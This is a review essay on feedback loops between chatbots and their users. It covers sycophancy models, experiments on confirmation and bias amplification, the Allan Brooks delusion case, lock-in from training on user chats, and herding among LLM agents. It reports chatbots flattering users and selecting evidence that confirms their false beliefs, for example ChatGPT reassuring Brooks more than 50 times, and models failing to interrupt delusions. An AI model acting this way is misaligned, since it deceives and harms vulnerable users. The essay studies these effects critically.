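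Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but has to work out how often it flatters her (π). She spiralled much less often than an unwarned user, but still significantly more often than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, she spiralled less because the flattery was frequent enough for her to notice and discount. Combining the warning with a chatbot restricted to true facts did not remove the effect either. That chatbot misled the warned user more than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

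Knowing about sycophancy is not enough, because when a user voices the false view and the chatbot supports it, she can't tell from that reply whether she is right or being flattered. She can only tell by comparing its replies to opposite opinions, and she voices the opposite opinion less often as she becomes surer of her own.

The rates depend on π, and a realistic value for it is hard to establish. Chandra and colleagues take a rough range of 50% to 70% from a test in which models often changed their answers after a user disagreed. But only about 15% of the cases in that test were changes from right to wrong, and changing an answer is different from selecting evidence. They also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that holds only for people who get all their evidence from the chatbot and take it seriously. A stubborn user, or one who asks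 a doctor, could easily do better.

### A model with two stable beliefs

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) asked how a user could get out of such a spiral. Their preprint, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describes belief by a number $H$, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the delusional view. At zero she is undecided, and positive values mean that she leans towards the delusion. In the simplest version,

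$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-2r\sinh H.$$

Here $r$ is how readily she switches between the two views without the chatbot. This switching pulls her back towards indecision. The feedback strength $a$ is the product of two gains, how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she responds to flattery. If $a$ is below $2r$, she always returns to zero. Above $2r$, zero becomes unstable and she settles on the side she was leaning towards.

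With $r$ at 0.5, the threshold lies at $a=1$. Crossing it need not make the user nearly certain, since her stable belief is about 90% at $a=2$ and reaches 99% only when $a$ is nearly 11. Because this version treats the two views alike, the chatbot can also lock the user into the true view. Below the threshold, she stays undecided even on a question with a clear answer. The full model allows a built-in lean towards one view.

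To get her out of the delusion, the model adds outside evidence, whose strength is the reliability of the sources, $\mu$, times the weight she gives them, $k_s$. The delusional state disappears when

$$k_s\mu> a\,\operatorname{arccosh}\!\left(\frac{a}{2r}\right)-\sqrt{a^2-4r^2}.$$

With $r$ at 0.5, this escape threshold is 0.33 when $a$ is 1.5 and 0.90 when $a$ is 2, so increasing the feedback by a third nearly triples the evidence she needs.

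This threshold holds only if the evidence keeps coming at a steady strength and she gives it the same weight however deluded she becomes. The second condition is doubtful because people in an echo chamber, as Nguyen defines it, have learned to distrust outside sources. The evidence also reaches her through the chatbot. If the chatbot selects sources that support her beliefs, the evidence term becomes part of the feedback and makes her delusion harder to escape.

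Ghosh and colleagues did not test any of this on people or estimate the parameters from real conversations, so nobody knows whether a given user is above or below either threshold. To test a chatbot for sycophancy, they suggest starting several separate conversations as an undecided user, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the chatbot supplies evidence for whichever side the user leans toward, it is probably following the user.

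### What happens with real people

Batista and Griffiths (2026) put a similar idea to the test in the preprint *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose users start with some evidence $d_0$, each picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability, and the chatbot makes up an example $d_1$ to fit it. If the users take the example for a fair sample, their average belief in any hypothesis $h$ does not change:

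$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0).$$

Each user who sticks with one hypothesis grows more confident in it as the examples accumulate, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

To see whether people behave this way, they gave 557 participants a version of a classic puzzle. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got a new example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14.

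| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants whose chatbot had no special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. GPT-5.1 is newer than the model for which OpenAI claimed its two-thirds reduction in sycophancy, so a chatbot that flatters less may still present evidence selectively. In a fifth condition, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

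The fivefold gap between random and default examples comes from an exploratory comparison, and the planned comparison of discovery rates between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. The effect on confidence was much clearer. Participants also dropped out more often in the random condition, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether using the default chatbot was worse than working alone. The stakes were also low, since the task involved a rule about even numbers that had no bearing on participants' identities.

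People are harder to persuade on questions they care about. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had participants debate one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side. On a five-point scale, people's views changed by 0.87 points on average, compared with 0.75 in a control group who only read a statement, but the difference was not significant. The chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about the user. The average gap between person and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the person's position.

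Participants noticed the gap closing but underestimated how much it had closed. Someone who does not realise that the chatbot has given way may think it found her arguments convincing.

The researchers measured how far people's views moved but not in which direction, so someone who became more extreme counts the same as someone who became more moderate. Many participants also started near the end of the scale and had little room to become more extreme. The group sizes add up to 249, although the paper gives a total of 259. The experiment measured the chatbot's side of the interaction well, but it leaves open whether people harden their views over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that yields to them.

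### A case with a full transcript

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), by the New York Times reporters Hill and Freedman, reconstructs one long conversation from its transcript. Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with spectacular uses. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. He finally described the theory to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

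The reporters then asked Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to continue from parts of the transcript, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. The history of a conversation seems to matter as much as the model, and asking for a reality check inside the same conversation provides little outside evidence. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was being sycophantic, as Chandra and colleagues point out, but he kept believing it for some time.

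Other users' logs contain similar flattery. The preprint *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. In 36.3%, the chatbot summarised what the user had said, often extending it and telling users their ideas had great implications. Moore told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that chatbots defer to users and prolong conversations because this makes them better assistants, but have no way to slow down a conversation that is spiralling. The logs came from people who had been through delusional spirals, so they cannot show how common such flattery is in other people's chats.

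### Clinical harm and its causes

Changes in belief are much better documented than clinical harm. The Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group, had recorded almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, and reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. At least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o had been filed by October 2026, according to Digital Trends.

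These figures come from people who contacted a support group, a journalist or a lawyer, so they cannot show how often such cases occur. OpenAI has published an estimate for all its users, which Au Yeung and colleagues discuss. In 2025, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Nobody outside the company has checked this number. It also provides little evidence about whether the chatbot was responsible, because some people in any group of 800 million will have psychosis in a given week, whatever software they use.

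Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports early evidence from one large medical centre, where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. These patients may be more vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them, but the illness may also lead them to start using a chatbot heavily. The percentage alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

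Doctors do not recognise "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, and Au Yeung and colleagues prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open. In some cases the chatbot may have supplied the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Dramatic cases are also more likely to get into the news, and nobody has counted the people who use chatbots just as intensively without harm. To find out whether chatbots contribute to psychosis, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare those who become ill with those who don't. For now, Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that doctors assessing new psychosis ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs.

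The evidence is stronger on how chatbots respond to users who already seem deluded. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a test with simulated conversations in which every model reinforced delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one, and larger models did no better. These results date from 2025 and newer models may do better, but a vulnerable user could not rely on the models tested to interrupt the loop.

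### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that convinced them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory. Participants' belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. Belief changed much less in a control group who discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

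This does not contradict the evidence on sycophancy, because the researchers had broken the feedback loop. The chatbot argued against the user's opinion, using facts from outside the conversation. Many of the users gave this evidence some weight, even though people like them might be expected to reject it.

The chatbot in this experiment still selected facts for one side, and selected evidence shifts beliefs toward a false claim just as well as toward a true one. The result was good because the researchers had picked the right side. A company doing this for millions of people would have to decide which of its users' beliefs are false. It would not have to decide this in advance if its chatbot chose evidence without regard to the user's opinion, like the one that gave random examples in the number puzzle, but that chatbot would need a fair sample of evidence.

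## One AI adviser and many users

Millions of people ask the same few chatbots questions. If developers train later versions on what those people wrote, a belief can spread from a handful of users to all the others.

Suppose a few users believe that a supplement prevents migraines and mention it in their chats. The next version of the chatbot learns the claim from those chats and suggests the supplement to people who had never heard of it. Some of them take the answer as expert opinion and repeat it in their own chats. The version after that is trained on thousands of conversations containing the claim, and each one looks like a separate report, although nobody has tested the supplement.

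Qiu and colleagues call the danger "lock-in", meaning that a whole population becomes confident in a false belief and stays that way. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chats.

### The trust matrix

In the model, a group of agents tries to estimate one unknown number. Each agent takes one noisy measurement of it per round and also hears what others believe. Confidence is a count of measurements, so an agent with a confidence of 20 treats her belief as if 20 measurements supported it. Confidence changes by the rule

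$$q_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+Wq_t.$$

Here $p_t$ lists how many measurements each agent has taken by round $t$, and $q_t$ lists each agent's confidence in her overall belief. $W$ is the trust matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of $j$'s confidence that $i$ adds to her own. Each agent's overall belief is an average of her own measurements and the others' beliefs, weighted in the same way. The rule counts a user's evidence again each time it comes back through the adviser.

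Whether confidence grows uncontrollably depends on the spectral radius of the trust matrix $W$. If there are no new measurements, repeatedly multiplying a list of confidences by $W$ eventually makes their total grow or shrink by a steady average factor per round, which is the spectral radius. As with the loop gain, the threshold between growth and shrinkage is 1.

For one adviser and $N-1$ users who do not talk to each other, the radius is easy to find. Let $\lambda_1$ be the adviser's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ each user's trust in the adviser. If the adviser's confidence rises by 1, each user's rises by $\lambda_2$ in the next round. The adviser then hears this from all $N-1$ users and adds $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ for each. The loop gain is therefore $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, and the radius is its square root because the round trip takes two rounds. Both pass 1 at the same point,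 the self-amplification threshold:

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 users and equal trust in both directions, the trust threshold is 0.10. The table applies the rule to three levels of trust and shows how many measurements a user thinks her belief is worth.

| Trust | Radius | Loop gain | Round 10 | Round 50 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 25 | 238 | 524 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 33 | 713 | 2,800 |
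| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 43 | 6,764 | about 832,000 |
| Measurements taken by the whole group | | | 1,010 | 5,050 | 10,100 |

The three cases look similar after ten rounds. By round 50, a user with a trust of 0.11 is more confident than all the evidence in the group could justify, and by round 100 she is about 80 times too confident.

Below the threshold, the loop can help users. When trust is 0.09, a user's long-run confidence is 5.7 times what her own measurements support, but her belief is as accurate as if she had taken 22 times as many measurements, because it also draws on everyone else's. She is therefore underconfident. Users become overconfident only when trust exceeds about 0.099, just below the threshold.

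### How wrong the group ends up

Qiu and colleagues prove that when the radius exceeds 1, the group has zero probability of converging on the true value. As in any loop with a gain above 1, the early rounds set the group's belief, and later evidence barely changes it.

The preprint states this theorem for the wrong quantity. It claims that each agent's private estimate, the average of her own measurements, fails to converge on the truth. But that estimate does converge, by the law of large numbers, whatever the other agents believe. The theorem must be about the combined belief, because the proof deals with that quantity.

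A belief also counts as "false" here whenever it misses the exact truth, which is a weak sense of the word. In the example with a trust of 0.11, the typical final error is about 0.03 of the standard deviation of a single measurement, according to the model's equations. One person alone would need more than 1,200 measurements to get that close. The error is small because the users' mistakes are independent and mostly cancel out before the belief settles.

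The loop is much more harmful when users share an early mistake. Suppose every measurement in the first ten rounds is off by the same amount and every later one is unbiased. With a trust of 0.11, about 61% of the error remains permanently, but with a trust of 0.09 it fades to about 1% after 1,000 rounds. So in a large population, shared errors such as a popular misconception, which the model leaves out, are more of a danger than the random noise it includes.

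### Which assumptions matter

The basic result assumes that trust never changes. Qiu and colleagues extend it to trust that changes slowly and differs between users, provided that the sum of $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ over all users stays above 1 by some margin. The proof of this extension has a gap, because it relies on a theorem that requires a single number of steps in which every agent can influence every other. In a network with one adviser at the centre, influence takes an even number of steps between two users and an odd number between a user and the adviser, so no such number exists. The conclusion probably still holds, because the adviser's confidence still grows by a factor above 1 over each round trip between the adviser and the users.

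A more serious objection is that real users might lower their trust when the adviser turns out to be wrong. Each user in the model receives one outside measurement per round, and her private estimate converges on the truth while her combined belief does not. She never compares the two to check the adviser. If she did, and cut her trust when they differed by more than chance would explain, the radius might fall below 1 again. This comparison is harder in practice because people rarely keep their own evidence separate from what a chatbot has told them.

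If the adviser's trust in each user stays the same as more users join, the condition also implies that any chatbot with enough users must cross the threshold. With a trust of 0.01 in each direction, 10,000 users would reach it. If training instead divides a fixed amount of trust among the users, so that $\lambda_1=\Lambda/(N-1)$, the condition becomes $\Lambda\lambda_2>1$, which does not depend on the number of users. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to how training works, or estimated either λ for a real chatbot.

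Letting users talk to each other makes the threshold easier to cross if they also treat each other's beliefs as independent. In the example with a trust of 0.09, giving each user a combined trust of 0.19 in all the other users raises the radius from 0.9 to 1. Conversation could also help, since users may discover that they all got an idea from the same chatbot, but the model cannot represent that discovery.

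Finally, the agents estimate a single number with a correct answer. People hold opinions on thousands of subjects, many of which have no correct answer, and choose which ones to think about. This difference matters because Qiu and colleagues measured variety in real chats, not false beliefs.

### Simulated users

The simulation used 100 language-model agents and opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", which had access to the group's beliefs, and then updated its own. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The pattern held in eight runs, across different topics and starting opinions.

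In one logged exchange, an agent and the authority discussed whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis. The agent believed that her decision was selfish. The authority replied that the decision was a complex balance of duty and resilience, but the prompt for the agent's update listed the agent's own sentence as the authority's belief, apparently because of a software error. The agent then cited "the authority's confirmation" and moved to the stronger view that she had failed her ideals.

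The instructions also pushed the agents towards extreme views. They described the authority as an expert on the topic and required each agent to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. The agents received no outside evidence that could have moderated their views. The simulation shows that agents under these instructions converge on extreme views, but it doesn't test the threshold, because nobody translated phrases such as "moderately high trust" into values of λ.

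### Did real users' ideas narrow?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations took place over about a year and involved 167,062 users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then used a language model to extract more than five million concepts from the rest. An algorithm arranged these concepts into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad subjects near the root. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

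Their main measure, lineage diversity, picks pairs of concepts at random from what users wrote and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both:

$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in the branch that concepts $u$ and $v$ share. The score is 1 when all concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand concepts.

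The measure is very sensitive to repetition. In the same tree, it also falls to 0.5 if one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice and all other pairs are unrelated. This can happen when a single concept makes up about 3% of mentions. A lower score may mean that users' ideas are narrowing in general, or only that one subject has become popular.

Among value-laden concepts, diversity fell over the year for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both groups. Users may have divided their tasks between the two models, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large difference in value-laden concepts.

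The more direct test used the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If newer versions had learned users' earlier ideas and were repeating them back, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at those dates. On the main measure, it bent downwards at all three switches with enough data, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. The result was weakest for the last GPT-3.5 update, where topic entropy, an alternative measure of variety, rose slightly (p = 0.06) and three other measures showed no significant change.

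A separate analysis followed the 1% most active users and controlled for time, language and other differences. All six measures fell with each update, but only two falls were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.030), and neither would remain so after a strict correction for testing six measures. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The reported coefficients and variances imply that the falls in these three measures were also small, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation per update.

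A bend in the trend on a given date is better evidence than a gradual decline, since most other influences change smoothly. But with only three dates, a coincidence is quite possible. News events or the school calendar could change what people ask about, and a new version may answer differently, which would change users' follow-up questions without any loop. The new versions could also have become less varied for reasons unrelated to users, such as training on other models' text. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

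The data also cover only part of the loop. OpenAI may not have trained on conversations from this site, so the analysis assumes that the site's users resembled ChatGPT users in general. In a workshop abstract, Qiu and colleagues say that earlier signs of falling diversity in ChatGPT usage data prompted the study. Usage data therefore helped to suggest the hypothesis and were also used to test it, which is another reason to test it on new data. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users. A company with its own chatbot could run a much larger trial.

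### From people to AI and back to people

Experiments can track a bias through a human–AI feedback loop more closely than usage data can. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) began with a very small human bias. They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

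The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad. They then showed the network's answers to 50 new participants, who first judged each group of faces themselves. These participants had no bias at the start, when they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over six blocks of trials, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, reaching 61.4% in the last block.

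In one pass through the loop, a human bias of 3 percentage points grew to 6 points on average and 11 by the end, roughly two to four times its original size. Nobody trained a second network on the new answers, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing. It could not have grown at this rate for long, since a bias cannot exceed 50 points.

Noise in the labels explains why the network exaggerated the bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", it learned a bias of just 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it called every group sad. If the labels contain no other pattern, the best strategy is to always answer "sad", which is right 53% of the time. The participants' answers fell between these extremes, with an accuracy of 63%. A model trained to predict inconsistent human judgements is therefore likely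 to turn slight biases into strong ones.

The bias did not increase when people replaced the network in the same chain. Participants who had studied other people's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and those who then saw these participants' answers did not change significantly from their baseline. People also switched their answer less often when a human partner disagreed with them (11% of the time) than when the AI did (33%).

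To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the name, the researchers also swapped the labels.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when it disagreed | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |

People gave way to the same answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labeled an AI. If users' trust in the AI also doubled in the model of Qiu and colleagues, the radius in the example with a radius of 0.9 would rise to about 1.27. The comparison is loose, because switching an answer is not the same as adding someone's confidence to one's own, but it suggests that how a company presents its adviser could determine which side of the threshold a population is on.

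People can amplify bias without AI, however. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues found that participants in a social network made biased decisions more often than participants working alone. Their task involved motivational bias, where people have a reason to prefer one answer, whereas participants in the faces experiment gained nothing from seeing a face as sad. That difference may explain why the human chain in the faces experiment stayed stable, so the result does not show that human groups are generally safe.

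Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people notice such influence. In another task, 120 participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one was correct on average but noisy, and one overstated the share by about 25 points. Working with the biased algorithm raised participants' own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only that algorithm for longer, the bias rose by about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. This suggests that users may not protect themselves by lowering their trust in a biased adviser.

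The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error on the task from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they always answered before seeing its estimate. An adviser with good outside evidence can therefore improve its users' judgement through the same loop that lets a biased one distort it.

A final experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants had to choose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing some of these images and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot got the same result when they repeated the experiment with slight changes.

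They leave open how long any of these effects last. Duration is crucial for a loop through training data because months can pass between model versions. A bias that wears off within a day will appear in few of the conversations used to train the next version.

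## Agents that see each other's recommendation counts

The loops described so far mostly involved people. AI agents can also form a loop among themselves without exchanging arguments, just by seeing how many earlier agents chose each option.

### The Music Lab and information cascades

Researchers first measured this kind of loop in people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music market called the Music Lab. The researchers offered the same 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to and could download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own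 world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

Comparing the parallel worlds separates luck from quality. If a song comes third in one world and fortieth in another, the song itself cannot explain the difference. A real hit has only one history, and people can easily find reasons for its success afterwards.

In every world with counts, downloads were more unequal than among participants who chose independently. The worlds also differed from one another more than random halves of the independent group did. Both effects grew when the site listed the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

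Copying of this kind can be rational, as the economists Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explained in 1992 with the theory of information cascades. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Each person has a private hint about which is better and can see earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Each hint is right two times out of three. If the first two people follow their own hints and both choose A, the third should choose A even if her hint favours B, because two hints outweigh one. Since she would choose A whatever her hint was, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and should also choose A regardless of his own hint, as should everyone after him.

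The first two hints are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so one in five of these cascades leads to the worse restaurant. The chance is still one in five after a thousand people have joined, although pooling their hints would almost certainly have given the right answer. Every choice from the third onwards is worthless as evidence in Bara's sense.

Salganik and colleagues call their results similar but not identical to such cascades. Their participants could choose several songs, and no song was the right answer.

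Later experiments had mixed results. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports that one experiment found the order of the list added more unpredictability than social influence did, and another, in a supervised computer laboratory, found no effect of social influence. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that unpredictability depends on how a site uses the counts, and that the counts can help if the site lists products by quality. To do that, the site needs a measure of quality other than the counts.

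### The same experiment with 13 models

In an October 2026 preprint, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with language-model agents. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. The agents read titles and lyrics but heard no music. Each had a written profile with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

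Each agent saw all 48 song titles and picked four. It then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

For each of the 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents with "weak influence", where agents saw the counts beside titles in random order
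- eight worlds of 720 agents with "strong influence", where the list also put the most recommended songs first.

That makes 168,480 agents in all. The independent world is the baseline, and a song's share of recommendations there serves as the measure of its intrinsic appeal to that model.

The first measure, divergence, captures how far a world with counts ended up from this baseline. If $p_w(i)$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in world $w$ and $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ is its share in the independent world, the divergence is

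$$D_w=\sum_i p_w(i)\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}.$$

(The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count first, because the formula would otherwise give infinity for a song that nobody recommended in the independent world.)

Suppose there are only two songs, and independent agents give 60% of their recommendations to song A and 40% to song B. The table uses natural logarithms.

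| World | Song A | Song B | Calculation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 40% | | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) | 0.09 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) | 0.33 |

Recommendations are equally concentrated in both worlds, but the second has diverged more because its winner is the song that independent agents liked less.

The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same counts rule. In the example, it is 60 percentage points for each song. If both worlds had ended with the same 20%–80% split between the songs, unpredictability would be zero, although both would have diverged by 0.33. Comparing parallel worlds shows how much the outcome depends on luck, but it can miss an error that every world repeats. Comparing the worlds with the independent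 baseline would catch that error, unless the agents also make it when they choose alone.

The third measure tests whether a world corrects itself. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the song ranking in each half matched the independent ranking. A closer match in the later half means the world was correcting itself.

### How the models compared with people

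Every model diverged from its own baseline when its agents could see counts. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The eight models that do not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

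Unpredictability can be expressed as the share of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match another world. Under strong influence, the reported average works out to 57%, with about 37% for reasoning models and 70% for the others. For two random halves of the independent agents, the share is about 7%. Reasoning models were on average only slightly less predictable than people, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

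A world's outcome depended heavily on its first 30 agents. The table gives the correlations between songs' final shares and their shares in the independent world, and between the first 30 agents' choices and those of all later agents.

| Population | Independent world, weak | First 30, weak | Independent world, strong | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
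| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents with the same tastes would agree even without copying, so comparing the columns is more informative than a high correlation with the first 30 alone. In all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than intrinsic appeal did. In Gemma 3 4B, they predicted later choices almost perfectly, and intrinsic appeal hardly mattered. When people saw the songs in random order, their later choices followed intrinsic appeal much more closely than they followed the first 30 downloads.

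In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the ranking also moved closer to the independent ranking. The average match rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. In the model populations, some worlds moved closer to the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

Models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so 13 models are too few to tell whether capability or reasoning matters. Lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction. With less randomness in the models' answers, average divergence in the eight non-reasoning models rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

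### What the human comparison can support

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because the two experiments used different tasks. People listened to real recordings, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded songs for themselves, whereas agents read lyrics, always assessed four songs and recommended them to others. Nobody has run the agents' task with people, so some of the ninefold gap may come from the difference in tasks.

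The order of the list also complicates the comparison. People strongly favoured the top of a list even when the order was random, whereas most of the models hardly did. The reported ratios fit this. Putting popular songs first raised the models' divergence by about 65%, but people's divergence must have risen nearly fourfold for the gap to shrink from nine times to four. Part of the human herding under strong influence may therefore come from reading from the top, in which case the gap in sensitivity to the counts themselves is larger than it looks.

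Each population also consisted of copies of one model. Profiles gave the agents different tastes, but probably not very different ways of responding to a count. A mixed population might include some agents that ignore the counts, as some people do. The agents could not talk to each other, and nobody rewarded them for accuracy or for conforming.

### How a shortlist preserves early luck

An agent could recommend only songs it had picked by title, and it could pick only four. Suppose two songs are equally good, so that half of the agents who read either one recommend it, but the first song has a lucky early lead. The lead attracts attention until 60% of agents read the first song and 5% read the second. After another 100 agents, the first song has gained about 30 recommendations and the second two or three. Readers liked both equally, but hardly anyone read the second. (The agents also saw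 the counts while they judged the lyrics, so a lead could influence their verdicts as well as their choice of what to read.)

When the researchers let agents under strong influence assess 12 songs instead of four, divergence fell in all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell much less, from 57% of recommendations to 48% by the measure above. A longer shortlist weakens the loop, but agents still use the counts to decide what goes on it.

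In the preprint *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) showed agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. The agents chose the articles they would want to read in full, with no limit on the number. Five communities of 100 agents saw how many earlier agents had selected each article, and five did not.

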